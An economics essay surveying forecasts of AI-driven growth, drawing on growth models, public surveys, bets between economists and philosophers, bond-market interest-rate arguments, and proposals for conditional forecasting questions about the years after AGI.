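Output rises by more than TFP because automation attracts investment. When a machine takes over a task, its owner receives the money that used to pay a worker's wage, so building more machines becomes profitable. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI, which adds more to output than the rise in TFP does. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply more capital than five years of saving at past rates would provide, since much of the equipment is computers that the whole world can help to finance. If investors supplied capital much less readily,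 GDP in the extreme scenario would be only 21% higher than without AI.

The speed of AI adoption matters as much as the final amount of AI use. For annual growth to reach 15%, the share of work done with AI has to rise from 1.4% to 30% in three and a half years. If all the same changes took seven years, the extra growth at the same stage would be about half as large, and the economy would grow about 9% a year.

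The model also doesn't show whether such growth would last. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, mainly because they leave out robots. If their curves for the extreme scenario continued, the share of work done with AI would rise more slowly each year, by 12 percentage points in 2030, 9 in 2031 and 5 in 2032, because only 62% of work is cognitive and AI would already be doing most of it. Growth would then slow unless AI kept getting better at the same tasks or robots took over physical ones.

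Faster research contributes almost nothing by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. They also leave out catastrophes, financial crises and any slump in spending caused by unemployment, so the 15% figure applies to a future in which AI does what its users want.

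### What American adults expect

In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about the model's inputs. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long workers displaced by AI would need to find a new kind of job.

Of the respondents, 24% thought AI could already build a working software product, and 58% expected it to by 2030. Fewer (39%) expected AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, and 40% answered "never". The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of the work it could do.

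Korinek and colleagues then ran each person's answers through the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in the year before 2030, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of the results ran from 3% to 10%. Nobody in the survey gave a growth forecast, so these figures combine the public's views on AI with the researchers' views on economics. They also cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, who may have thought more about AI than the other respondents.

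The median result implies average growth of about 3.7% a year from 2025 to 2029. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, the median for the same period was 2.4%. The samples and dates differ, but the gap suggests that many people either have not worked out what their expectations about AI imply for the economy or would reject how the model derives growth from those expectations.

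### The case for 4–5% growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. Yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for rich countries. Moll has also bet on a related claim. Moll and Imas's view is consistent with the finding by Karger and colleagues that people can agree about AI and still disagree about growth.

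Moll and Imas accept that a textbook growth model can produce explosive growth once machines replace labour, but they argue that this result requires five assumptions to all hold.

- **Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.** An AI that can do a job in a test may still need new software, permits and managers who trust it before a firm can use it.
- **People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.** They might instead spend more on scarce land, on jobs too messy to automate fully, or on services they value because a person provides them, such as a live concert. Automated goods would then have a shrinking weight in GDP, however fast their output grew.
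- **Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would be without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. If they didn't spend or invest it, firms would have no reason to produce so much.
- **AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.** Jones, who warned of an attack on the financial system, also names virology laboratories as a target.
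- **AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.** Without this, automation might raise output once, and growth would then fade.

Moll and Imas also cite Anthropic's model, in which growth reaches double digits only in the extreme scenario. This is weak support for their view, because Korinek and colleagues chose the three scenarios to cover a wide range and didn't say any of them was likely.

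### Replies from people who expect fast growth

Anthropic's extreme scenario counts against the claim that all five assumptions must hold. Growth reaches 15% even though AI does only 30% of work, robots do not improve, research hardly speeds up and bottlenecks are fairly strong (the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5). The GATE model gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that its growth may exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating 50–70%. GATE's elasticity is about 0.61, so its bottlenecks are weaker than those in Anthropic's model and much weaker than those in Jones and Tonetti's.

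Double-digit growth could happen for a few years without explosive research or nearly complete automation, though it may not last without them. Such growth would be harder to reach without rapid adoption. Workers have taken up chatbots faster than any of Anthropic's scenarios assumes for AI in general, which is some evidence for fast growth, but opening a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a company's work around AI. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, and Korinek and colleagues estimate that people used it only a tenth of the time on tasks where it could help.

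Those who expect fast growth also trust the trend more than AI's current effects. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete and finds more uncertainty about the trend's starting point than about its slope. If that is right, forecasts based on AI's present abilities will soon be out of date, and an error about the starting point would shift an acceleration by a few years but not prevent it. Moll and Imas mostly accept the trend in abilities, so this is a stronger objection to Acemoglu's estimate than to theirs.

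The effects of weak demand or cyberattacks would have to be very large to change the conclusion. Owners of capital who expect high returns would probably invest much of their income in more data centres and power stations, and that spending would add to demand. To cut growth from 15% to 10%, cyberattacks would have to cause new losses of about 5% of US output, or $1.7 trillion, and losses would have to rise by another 5% of output every year. A single disaster could do that much damage, but growth might recover afterwards.

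The five assumptions are also likely to hold or fail together, so judging them separately and multiplying the odds can make the outcome look less likely than it is. If each had an independent 60% chance, all five would hold only 8% of the time. But an AI that could do most office work would probably also be good at research and at defending computer networks, and companies would have more reason to adopt it quickly.

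None of this makes double-digit growth likely. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said that he doesn't expect average US growth of 30% over ten years. GATE also assumes a planner who invests the optimal amount, which in the model is about $25 trillion for 2025 alone. US spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year by late 2026. Moll and Imas have good reason to doubt that firms will adopt AI fast enough, but "extremely unlikely" is too strong for a period of 15 years. If the economy stayed near the modest scenario until 2030, there would still be a decade left for something like the extreme scenario to happen.

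### Forecasting levels before growth rates

Moll and Imas advise people to first ask how much richer the country will be in 15 years, and then work out the growth rate.

| Output in 15 years, if it is 1 now | Growth a year | Output in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 4 |
| 5 | 11.3% | 25 |
| 10 | 16.6% | 100 |

Output doubles in 15 years if it grows by only 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, just above the top of Amodei's range, it would grow tenfold in the same period. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, the annual rate needed to double output by year 15 rises to 6.1% for the remaining ten.

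They "bet" that most people would give lower growth rates if asked this way, but cite no experiment that has tested it. None of the surveys discussed so far randomly asked some people for levels and others for rates. Their prediction is plausible, because people tend to underestimate compound growth. Someone who expects 10% annual growth might guess that output will be two and a half times as large in 15 years, when it would actually be 4.2 times as large.

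That bias would lower the answers without making them more accurate. If people underestimate compounding, a person asked for a level may give one that is too low for what they believe about machines and investment. It would be safer to ask for both a level and a growth rate and have the forecaster reconcile them. This would also catch the opposite mistake, in which someone says "15% a year" without noticing that it means an eightfold increase in 15 years.

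### Data centres and productivity

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, meaning it would grow 3.4% in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace. This is faster than the 2% that Korinek and colleagues assume for an economy without AI, but not unusual for the US, where growth reached 4.7% in 1999, during the dot-com boom.

Heavy spending by AI companies has had little effect on US GDP so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. About one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to American investment but not to American output. Furman found that the buildout had raised GDP by only about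 0.3%.

That is an increase in the level of GDP since mid-2024, so it added only a little over 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. The effect roughly doubles, to 0.6% of GDP, if one includes extra spending by shareholders who feel richer because share prices rose. Higher interest rates offset some of the boom by discouraging other investment. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

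Furman warns that this is one model and not the definitive truth. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that AI is a major contributor to recent US growth, contrary to economists who play down AI investment.

Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the finished centre helps other businesses, so even a larger contribution from construction would not show that AI had made the economy more productive. Investment does show what companies expect, and Wachter and Wachter (2026) use it to study those expectations in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*. But investors have often been wrong about how soon a technology would pay off.

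Evidence of higher productivity is much weaker. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs debatable and leaves them out of his estimate. Morningstar notes that US productivity growth picked up well before most people used AI, perhaps because a shortage of workers led firms to buy labour-saving equipment. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that governments may already be relying on gains that have not appeared. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which forecasts US government finances, assumed for the first time that AI would raise future output per worker, so tax revenue will be lower than planned if it doesn't.

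### Nordhaus's tests and the Stanford tracker

In 2021 William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize in economics, proposed six signs that an economy was approaching a "singularity" driven by information technology. He looked for the following:

- firms can easily replace labour with capital
- productivity growth is rising
- capital's share of income is rising
- the economy is using more and more capital for each unit of output
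- computers and software make up a growing share of capital
- a growing part of productivity growth is missing from official accounts

He concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a version of these tests every month.

The Stanford researchers kept the tests for productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. They dropped two others because timely data are hard to find, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because they weren't sure which way it would move. The ratio could rise if companies built a lot of equipment before it produced much, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where the ratio is about 18% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. But once machines could build more machines, each unit of capital should produce more and the ratio should fall.

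They also added measures such as output growth, interest rates and electricity generation, bringing the total to 12. For each one, they used data up to 2019 to simulate what would have happened without a takeoff. A result higher than 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of takeoff, and one higher than 95% as strong evidence. In June 2026, seven indicators were neutral, three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The researchers saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff".

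Output growth, TFP growth and growth in output per hour were all neutral. The two strong results, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, had both been rising for years before modern AI. The method compares today's figures with 2010 levels instead of extending the earlier trend, so a slow shift that began in the 1990s can look like strong evidence of takeoff.

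Even with no takeoff, about two or three of the 12 indicators would give at least mild evidence of one by chance, if the simulations were accurate and the indicators were independent. Five did, which is slightly suggestive, but the indicators that rose mostly measure what companies are buying, and those that measure what the economy produces have not moved.

### Why quiet data fit both slow and fast growth

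Korinek and colleagues say the muted data could mean that AI has only a modest effect or that the economy is at the very beginning of a much larger change. In their model, this ambiguity lasts for some time. The table gives the share of work done with AI in each scenario, calculated from their formulas.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
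| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4.0% | 12% | 30% |

At the end of 2026, the modest and extreme scenarios differ by only one percentage point of work. Interest rates, trade policy and the stock market could easily hide the effect of such a small difference on GDP. The gap grows to about five points a year later and 14 by the start of 2029, which would be hard to miss. The lack of a productivity boom in 2026 is therefore almost no evidence against fast growth by 2030, although two more years without a boom would be evidence against it.

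The data also don't show why growth is slow. In the model, the effect on GDP depends on the share of tasks AI can affect multiplied by how often people use it. The 4% in the modest scenario comes from an AI that can affect 20% of tasks and that people use 20% of the time. An AI that could affect 50% of tasks, as in the extreme scenario, would also do 4% of work if people used it only 8% of the time. With the other inputs unchanged, GDP would be the same in both cases. Growth would stay low in the first case until AI improved, but in the second, very capable AI would already exist, and growth could rise quickly once firms learned to use it or governments allowed them to.

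## Bets and interest rates

Official data can't yet show who is right about growth, so some people who disagree have bet on it. Unlike survey respondents, bettors lose money if they are wrong. Investors who lend to governments for 10 or 30 years can also lose money if they misjudge the future, and the interest rates they accept may show what they expect.

### The 2026 bet on US growth

In August 2026 Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill bet Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person would rise at least 15% within a year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records three separate bets. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against a separate $100,000 from Ho, who put up $200,000 of the $240,000 staked against fast growth.

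Each dollar staked on fast growth can win four. If a bettor gives fast growth a probability p, the average profit on that dollar is

4 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 5p − 1

This is zero when p is 20%, the break-even probability. People should expect to gain by betting on fast growth if they think it more likely than that, and by betting against it if they think it less likely. Neither side has to believe the probability is 20%; if MacAskill's probability is 30% and Moll's is 5%, MacAskill expects to gain $5,000 on average and Moll expects to gain $7,500.

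The odds show only that Moll's probability of 15% growth by 2033 is below about 20%. His writing is more informative, since he and Imas call even 10% growth extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but considers the disagreement genuine.

The bettors compare each quarter with the highest output per person recorded at least a year earlier, so that a recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell from 100 to 80, it would have to reach 115, not just 92, for MacAskill's side to win.

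The other clause counts only human beings in the population. Suppose output rises 20% in a country of 300 million people, and its statisticians start counting 100 million AI systems as residents. Output per resident falls 10%, but output per human rises 20%, and the bettors would use the second figure. The clause doesn't require those humans to be better off or in control, so the fast-growth side could win if a disaster raised output per survivor.

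The threshold is close to the growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where US GDP rises 15.4% in the year before 2030. If the population grew 0.5% that year, output per person would rise 14.8%, and Moll and Ho would narrowly win. The bettors have agreed to wait for the third official estimate if the result is between 14.5% and 15.5%.

The August terms list five bettors, but others seem to have joined since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which relays a November summary by Arnold Kling, puts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and the economist Robin Hanson on the other. It also gives Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000, which would fit a second bet the same size as MacAskill's, but it doesn't give separate stakes for Patel or Hanson.

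### Bets on the world economy to 2043 and 2044

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on 30% growth after human-level AI, made two longer bets in 2023, one with Ted Sanders and one with the economist Bryan Caplan. Barnett wins both if world output in any year before 2043 is more than 30% above its previous peak, as Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet*. Sanders staked $4,000 against Barnett's $1,000, and Caplan staked $2,000 against $500, so the break-even probability for each bet is again 20%.

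Barnett also wins the bet with Sanders if world primary energy use exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. A machine economy that statisticians overlooked would still need power, so growth missing from GDP might show up in energy figures. It could be missing from those too if machines became much more efficient or AI systems generated power that nobody reported.

Caplan pointed out that $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett were right. The loser will therefore pay what the stake would be worth if it had been invested in large American companies in July 2023. This keeps the prize meaningful as long as share prices keep up with the economy.

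Barnett reasoned that companies can copy software and build chips much faster than people can raise children, so an AI workforce could expand very quickly unless governments deliberately slowed it. Caplan expected hundreds of bottlenecks, above all political ones such as building permits that take a decade, and thought even a superb AI would have limited power to persuade regulators. But he asked how world output could "more than double in a year", when the bet requires only 30% growth. If he had the wrong threshold in mind, the odds he accepted are poor evidence of how likely he thinks 30% growth is.

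Holden Karnofsky wanted a bet that he would win if AI changed the economy drastically for better or worse. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed to pay him $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even on average if the probability of such a change is one in six. He believes he would have lost the same bet in every earlier 20-year period.

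Output quadruples in 20 years if it grows 7.2% a year. If it grows only 3% a year until 2034, it must then grow 11.5% a year for ten years to quadruple by 2044. Karnofsky could therefore win with steady growth well below 30% a year. If output instead grew 30% in one year and 3% in each of the other 19, Barnett would win his bets, but Karnofsky would lose his because output would reach only 2.3 times its 2024 level.

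Caplan will judge the result himself and has agreed to count production that official figures leave out. Karnofsky had in mind production by misaligned AI systems that make huge amounts of things for their own purposes, without selling them to people or attacking anyone. The table shows who would win each bet in several futures.

| Future | MacAskill or Moll | Barnett or Sanders | Barnett or Caplan | Karnofsky or Caplan |
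|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth above 30% a year from 2030, with or without human control | MacAskill | Barnett | Barnett | Karnofsky |
| One year above 30% by 2033, then about 3% | MacAskill | Barnett | Barnett | Caplan |
| Steady 8% a year from 2027 | Moll | Sanders | Caplan | Karnofsky |
| AGI soon, but fast growth only after 2044 | Moll | Sanders | Caplan | Caplan |
| Huge machine output that official figures omit | Moll | Barnett, if recorded energy use jumps | Probably Caplan | Karnofsky |
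| World output falls by more than half, but people survive | Moll | Sanders | Caplan | Karnofsky |
| Extinction | Nobody collects | Nobody collects | Nobody collects | Nobody collects |

A collapse would have the same winner as ordinary growth in the first three bets, and the same winner as a boom in Karnofsky's. None of the bets distinguishes a boom that people control from one in which they lose control.

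### Why the odds are not clean probabilities

The 20% break-even figure assumes that a dollar is equally useful to the bettor whichever side wins. If a dollar is worth only w times as much in a fast-growth future as in a slow one, the break-even probability at 4:1 odds becomes 1/(1 + 4w), which is 33% when w is 1/2 and 56% when w is 1/5. In the second case, people who thought fast growth slightly more likely than not would refuse the bet and so appear sceptical of fast growth.

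How far w falls depends on the bet. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. On that assumption, one year of 15% growth lowers w only to 0.87 and raises the break-even probability to 22%, so the correction to the 2033 bet is small if the boom has just begun. The correction is much larger for Karnofsky's bet. If his income follows world output, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to him after a fourfold boom, and he would need a 44% chance of that boom to break even. If output halved, a dollar would be worth twice as much to him, and a 9% chance of that outcome would be enough, assuming Caplan could still pay and shops still accepted dollars.

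The possibility of extinction distorts the odds further, because nobody could collect their winnings afterwards. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same difficulty when they looked for a bet. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone soon after growth accelerates can win the August bet only if the official figures are published before the extinction.

Some bettors care about more than the money. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, and the donation's value to MacAskill depends on how much good such charities could still do by then. All the August bettors have staked their reputations, and they rely on one another's honour because no third party holds the money.

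The odds look more like a convention than an estimate. Bettors agreed to 4:1 both for 15% growth in one country by 2033 and for 30% growth in the whole world by 2043, although these events could have very different probabilities. With so few people betting, the terms mostly show that somebody was willing to take each side.

A prediction market could combine many more bets. But Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, said in a podcast interview with Benzell and Fradkin (*Basil Halperin*) that he knew of no market on advanced AI or growth over long periods. The best he had found was on whether an AI would pass a demanding conversation test by 2030. He and two colleagues had used the bond market instead.

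### How growth or extinction would raise interest rates

A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save for that time, and people who expect everyone to be dead by then have none. Either way, fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded in *AGI and the EMH* that long-term real rates should be high if investors expect transformative AI, whether or not they expect it to be aligned.

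The mathematics describes a saver deciding whether to lend one more dollar. Suppose again that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Lending a dollar costs the saver 1/C₀ in satisfaction today, where C₀ is this year's consumption. Next year it brings back 1 + r dollars, each worth 1/C₁. The saver discounts that gain for impatience, at a rate ρ, and multiplies it by s, the chance of being alive to enjoy it. Interest rates adjust until the saver has no reason to lend more or less:

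1/C₀ = s × (1 + r) / [(1 + ρ) × C₁]

If consumption grows at a rate g, then C₁/C₀ is 1 + g, and the equation becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g) / s

This is a simple case of an Euler equation. When survival is certain and the rates are low, it is approximately r = ρ + g. The more general form is r = ρ + γg, where γ is larger if extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer. Chow and colleagues set γ at 1 and ρ at 1%, so growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. In the data they examined, real rates had never exceeded 5%.

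The equation also shows why we can't tell from a high interest rate which outcome investors expect. If growth stays at 2% but people see a 21.5% chance of extinction each year, the real rate is again 31%.

Explosive growth and extinction are even harder to tell apart from long-term bond rates. Chow and colleagues modelled the 30-year real rate using Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast, which gives transformative AI about a 63% chance of arriving by 2052. In their model, AI either raises growth to 30% a year or kills everyone. The rate is 2.8% if people expect no transformative AI, 5.8% if they are sure it will be aligned, and 6.3% if they are sure it will not. The last two rates are close because extinction would make a bond's payout worthless, and 20 years of 30% growth would make people 190 times richer, so they would gain almost nothing from another dollar.

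### Prices that might separate growth from extinction

Share prices are an ambiguous sign of whether investors expect transformative AI. Extinction would make shares worthless, while faster growth would raise both profits and the interest rate that investors use to discount them. For each extra percentage point of growth, dividends grow one point faster and the discount rate rises by γ points. If γ is above 1, faster growth therefore lowers share prices, as does a higher risk of extinction. Profits might also go to companies that don't sell shares to the public, or to a government that seized the technology.

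In their academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues also consider land and commodities. Both could become extremely valuable if AI replaced workers but could not replace land or minerals. High interest rates and soaring land prices would then suggest that investors expect growth, while high rates and falling land prices would suggest that they fear extinction. The second pattern would be harder to interpret because high interest rates alone lower land prices.

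A more precise method compares two assets that pay out on the same date. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) show in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that a higher chance of extinction lowers both prices by the same proportion, which leaves their ratio unchanged. A higher chance of abundance so extreme that extra money is worthless has the same effect. So if the ratio moves, investors must have changed their minds about something else, such as inflation or growth in futures where money still matters.

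Two government bonds could illustrate this. One pays $100 in a year. The other pays $100 increased by the percentage that output grows over the year, so it pays $130 if output grows 30%. The prices below come from the equation above, with ρ at 1% and consumption growing at the same rate as output.

| What investors expect | Price of the ordinary bond | Price of the bond linked to output |
|---|---|---|
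| 2% growth | $97 | $99 |
| 30% growth | $76 | $99 |
| 2% growth and a 21.5% chance of extinction | $76 | $78 |

The ordinary bond has the same price in the last two rows, but the linked bond does not. Under fast growth, the linked bond pays more dollars, but each is worth less to investors. These effects cancel exactly only when γ is 1. Under a threat of extinction, the linked bond loses value along with everything else. For any γ, expectations of faster growth raise the linked bond's price relative to the ordinary bond's. These prices would still not show whether investors expected people to remain in control during a boom, or what they thought of output that official figures omit.

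### What long-term rates show

Halperin said in an interview that by May 2026 the US real interest rate was about 1.8% on 10-year loans and 2.6% on 30-year loans. He considered the 10-year rate normal for the past 25 years and the 30-year rate slightly high. Both had been about 1.6% at the end of 2022.

| Chance of transformative AI in the model of Chow and colleagues | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
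|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% within ten years | 6.5 points |
| 50% within five years | 13 points |

The 30-year rate has risen by about one point since 2022, which on its own would fit a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But many other things affect interest rates. Chow and colleagues attributed a two-point rise in the 30-year rate during 2022 mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and decisions by central banks. Halperin thought AI might explain a little of the rise since the pandemic. If the model is roughly right, investors as a group do not expect a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years.

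Halperin expects transformative AI sooner than bond prices seem to imply. He gave a 10–15% chance of "things getting really crazy" before 2030, and at least an even chance of transformative AI between 2035 and 2050. Those dates are about as early as Cotra's, which raise the 30-year interest rate to 5.9% in Halperin's model. He uses interest rates to check the most extreme forecasts and bases his own forecasts mostly on trends in AI.

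Chow and colleagues found the link between growth and interest rates that the argument depends on, though it is weaker than the 31% example suggests. They compared real rates with professional forecasts of growth over ten years, using surveys that covered 89 countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. Expected growth explained at most 27% of the variation in rates, and usually far less. If the same relationship held for much larger changes, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to rates instead of 28, which would still be unmistakable. An increase from 2% to 5% would add only about 1.6 points, which ordinary movements in rates could easily hide. Today's rates are therefore much better evidence against a general expectation of 30% growth than against the 4–5% that Moll and Imas think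 reasonable.

The evidence on how the prospect of extinction would affect saving is indirect. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases show that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But a dying person may still save for children who will survive, and nobody has observed a market in which investors feared that everyone would die.

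### Why rates could stay low before fast growth

Uncertainty can keep real interest rates low even when expected growth is high. People value a safe bond most in the futures where they are poor, so a small chance of disaster can offset the effect of a large chance of riches. The hypothetical forecaster's four futures had a mean growth rate of 9%, including a 30% chance of sustained high growth and a 10% chance of collapse. If everyone held these views, the equation would give a five-year real rate of 3.2%, almost the same as if everyone were certain of 2% growth.

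That result depends on the government still paying its debts after the collapse. If it stopped paying, or if humanity went extinct, the bond would be worth nothing in that future and the rate would be 12%. Low interest rates are therefore weaker evidence against explosive growth if investors also fear a disaster that they and their bonds would survive. This might explain why bond yields look ordinary even though Wachter and Wachter infer high expected growth, with very wide uncertainty, from AI companies' spending.

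Chow and colleagues also considered the objection that if only a small elite expects to get rich, everyone else may go on saving. They replied that the elite would own much of the wealth, so its reluctance to save would dominate the market, and that 30% growth was unlikely to leave most people unaffected. But the people who get rich from AI may not be the ones who set the price of safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

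Small changes in assumptions can reverse the predicted effect of AI expectations on interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to own wealth before transformative AI arrives. In that model, the expectation of AI could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough.

Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". Phil Trammell has shown that if growth keeps bringing new goods, an extra dollar can stay just as valuable however rich people become. For example, someone who expects a cure for ageing to go on sale in 2040 has a good reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues accept that interest rates would then respond to the threat of extinction but not to aligned AI. The same is true if people care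 only about being richer than their neighbours.

In the equation, a 2% chance of extinction each year raises the interest rate by only about two points, because savers still give survival a weight of 98%. This accounts for some people's objection that nobody would save less under a threat of extinction, since those who spent everything would be ruined if the world survived. A stronger objection is that ordinary savers may not think about extinction at all. Chow and colleagues reply that professional investors can move prices even if households ignore the future, because prices depend more on people with more money to invest.

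Those investors would have a lot to gain. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value, so anyone who sees the rise coming can profit by selling borrowed bonds and buying them back later at a lower price. The average US government bond in private hands loses about 4% of its value for each percentage point that rates rise. Investors held $17 trillion of these bonds when Chow and colleagues wrote, so a three-point rise would cut their value by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Paul Christiano had said publicly that he was betting against 30-year bonds in this way. Unlike MacAskill, a trader doesn't have to wait for growth, since the trade pays off as soon as other investors change their minds.

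The trade is still risky. Rates can move the wrong way for years, and a trader may run out of money before being proved right. The trade also makes no money if AI kills everyone overnight, before other investors change their minds. Even a profit wouldn't prove much about AI, because anyone who bet against long-term bonds at the start of 2022 made money when inflation and central banks pushed rates up. Andrey Fradkin, one of Halperin's interviewers, suspected that bond prices would be a late signal. He argued that by the time enough investors expected 30% growth, the construction of data centres and power stations would already have made it obvious.

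### How bond yields move when new AI models appear

Andrews and Farboodi examined how US government bond yields moved before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point on average and were still lower six weeks later. Yields should have risen if AI news had made investors expect either faster growth or extinction.

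To see whether this could be chance, the researchers repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. A fall this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days before and after a release, after correcting for the many bonds tested, and about 13% of the time over 30 days on each side. The falls were clear only around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier. Share prices, including Nvidia's, showed no consistent reaction.

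In their simplest model, where γ is 2, the average release either lowered expected growth by 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, by 0.1 points. The price ratio of ordinary to inflation-linked bonds also moved at long maturities, so a change in the chance of such outcomes can't be the whole explanation.

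It seems unlikely that impressive new models would make investors expect slower growth, and Andrews and Farboodi list other reasons yields might fall even when investors expect faster growth. AI might shift income away from the people who buy safe bonds, leading them to save more, as in Maresca's later model. It might enrich wealthy households that save most of what they earn. Faster growth would also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept less interest.

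The size of the effect is a reason for caution. If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered long-term rates by a tenth of a percentage point, together they would have lowered them by three points. But the 30-year real rate rose by about one point after 2022. Either most of the effect faded after the six weeks that Andrews and Farboodi measured, or other forces pushed rates up by about four points over the same years, which seems implausible.

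## Conditional questions that would tell the futures apart

A bet or a bond price doesn't show whether investors expect people to stay in control during an AI boom, and a low growth forecast doesn't show why growth would be low. Researchers could find out by asking forecasters conditional questions.

### The parts of a conditional question

"How fast will the economy grow after AGI?" is too vague for anyone to settle. A more precise version might be:

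> Suppose a preselected panel rules that AI can do 95% of remote jobs as cheaply and as well as a professional, and that none of the five largest economies bans or caps its use in the next five calendar years. What will average annual growth in gross world product be over those years, according to the World Bank? If the World Bank stops publishing figures, the International Monetary Fund's will replace them. If neither publishes any, a second panel will estimate growth from electricity use and trade.

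| Part | In the example | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The panel's ruling | Forecasters start the clock at different times |
| Condition | No ban or cap | The answer mixes slow adoption with deliberate restriction |
| Time window | The next five calendar years | Some people forecast the fifth year and others the average |
| Data series | World Bank figures | People argue afterwards about which source counts |
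| Fallback rule | Other figures, then an estimate | Organisers cancel the question just when the outcome is worst |

Question writers also have to choose their thresholds carefully. In the Forecasting Research Institute project described in *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had writers imagine cases in which a question would resolve as "yes" although the event that mattered had not happened, and the reverse. The writers also adjusted thresholds that made one answer almost certain, because people learn little from an answer they already expected. For the same reason, a question about 10% growth may be more useful than one about 100% growth.

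### Six questions about the years after AGI

The questions below are illustrative. "Control" needs a definition that a panel can apply. People might count as in control if human officials in at least eight of the ten largest economies could replace or shut down the AI systems that run their country's government, armed forces and biggest banks.

1. How many years after AGI will world output first be at least 10% above every earlier year?
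2. What will average growth be in years 1–5, 6–10 and 11–20 after AGI?
3. If growth exceeds 15% in some year, in how many of the next ten years will it exceed 10%?
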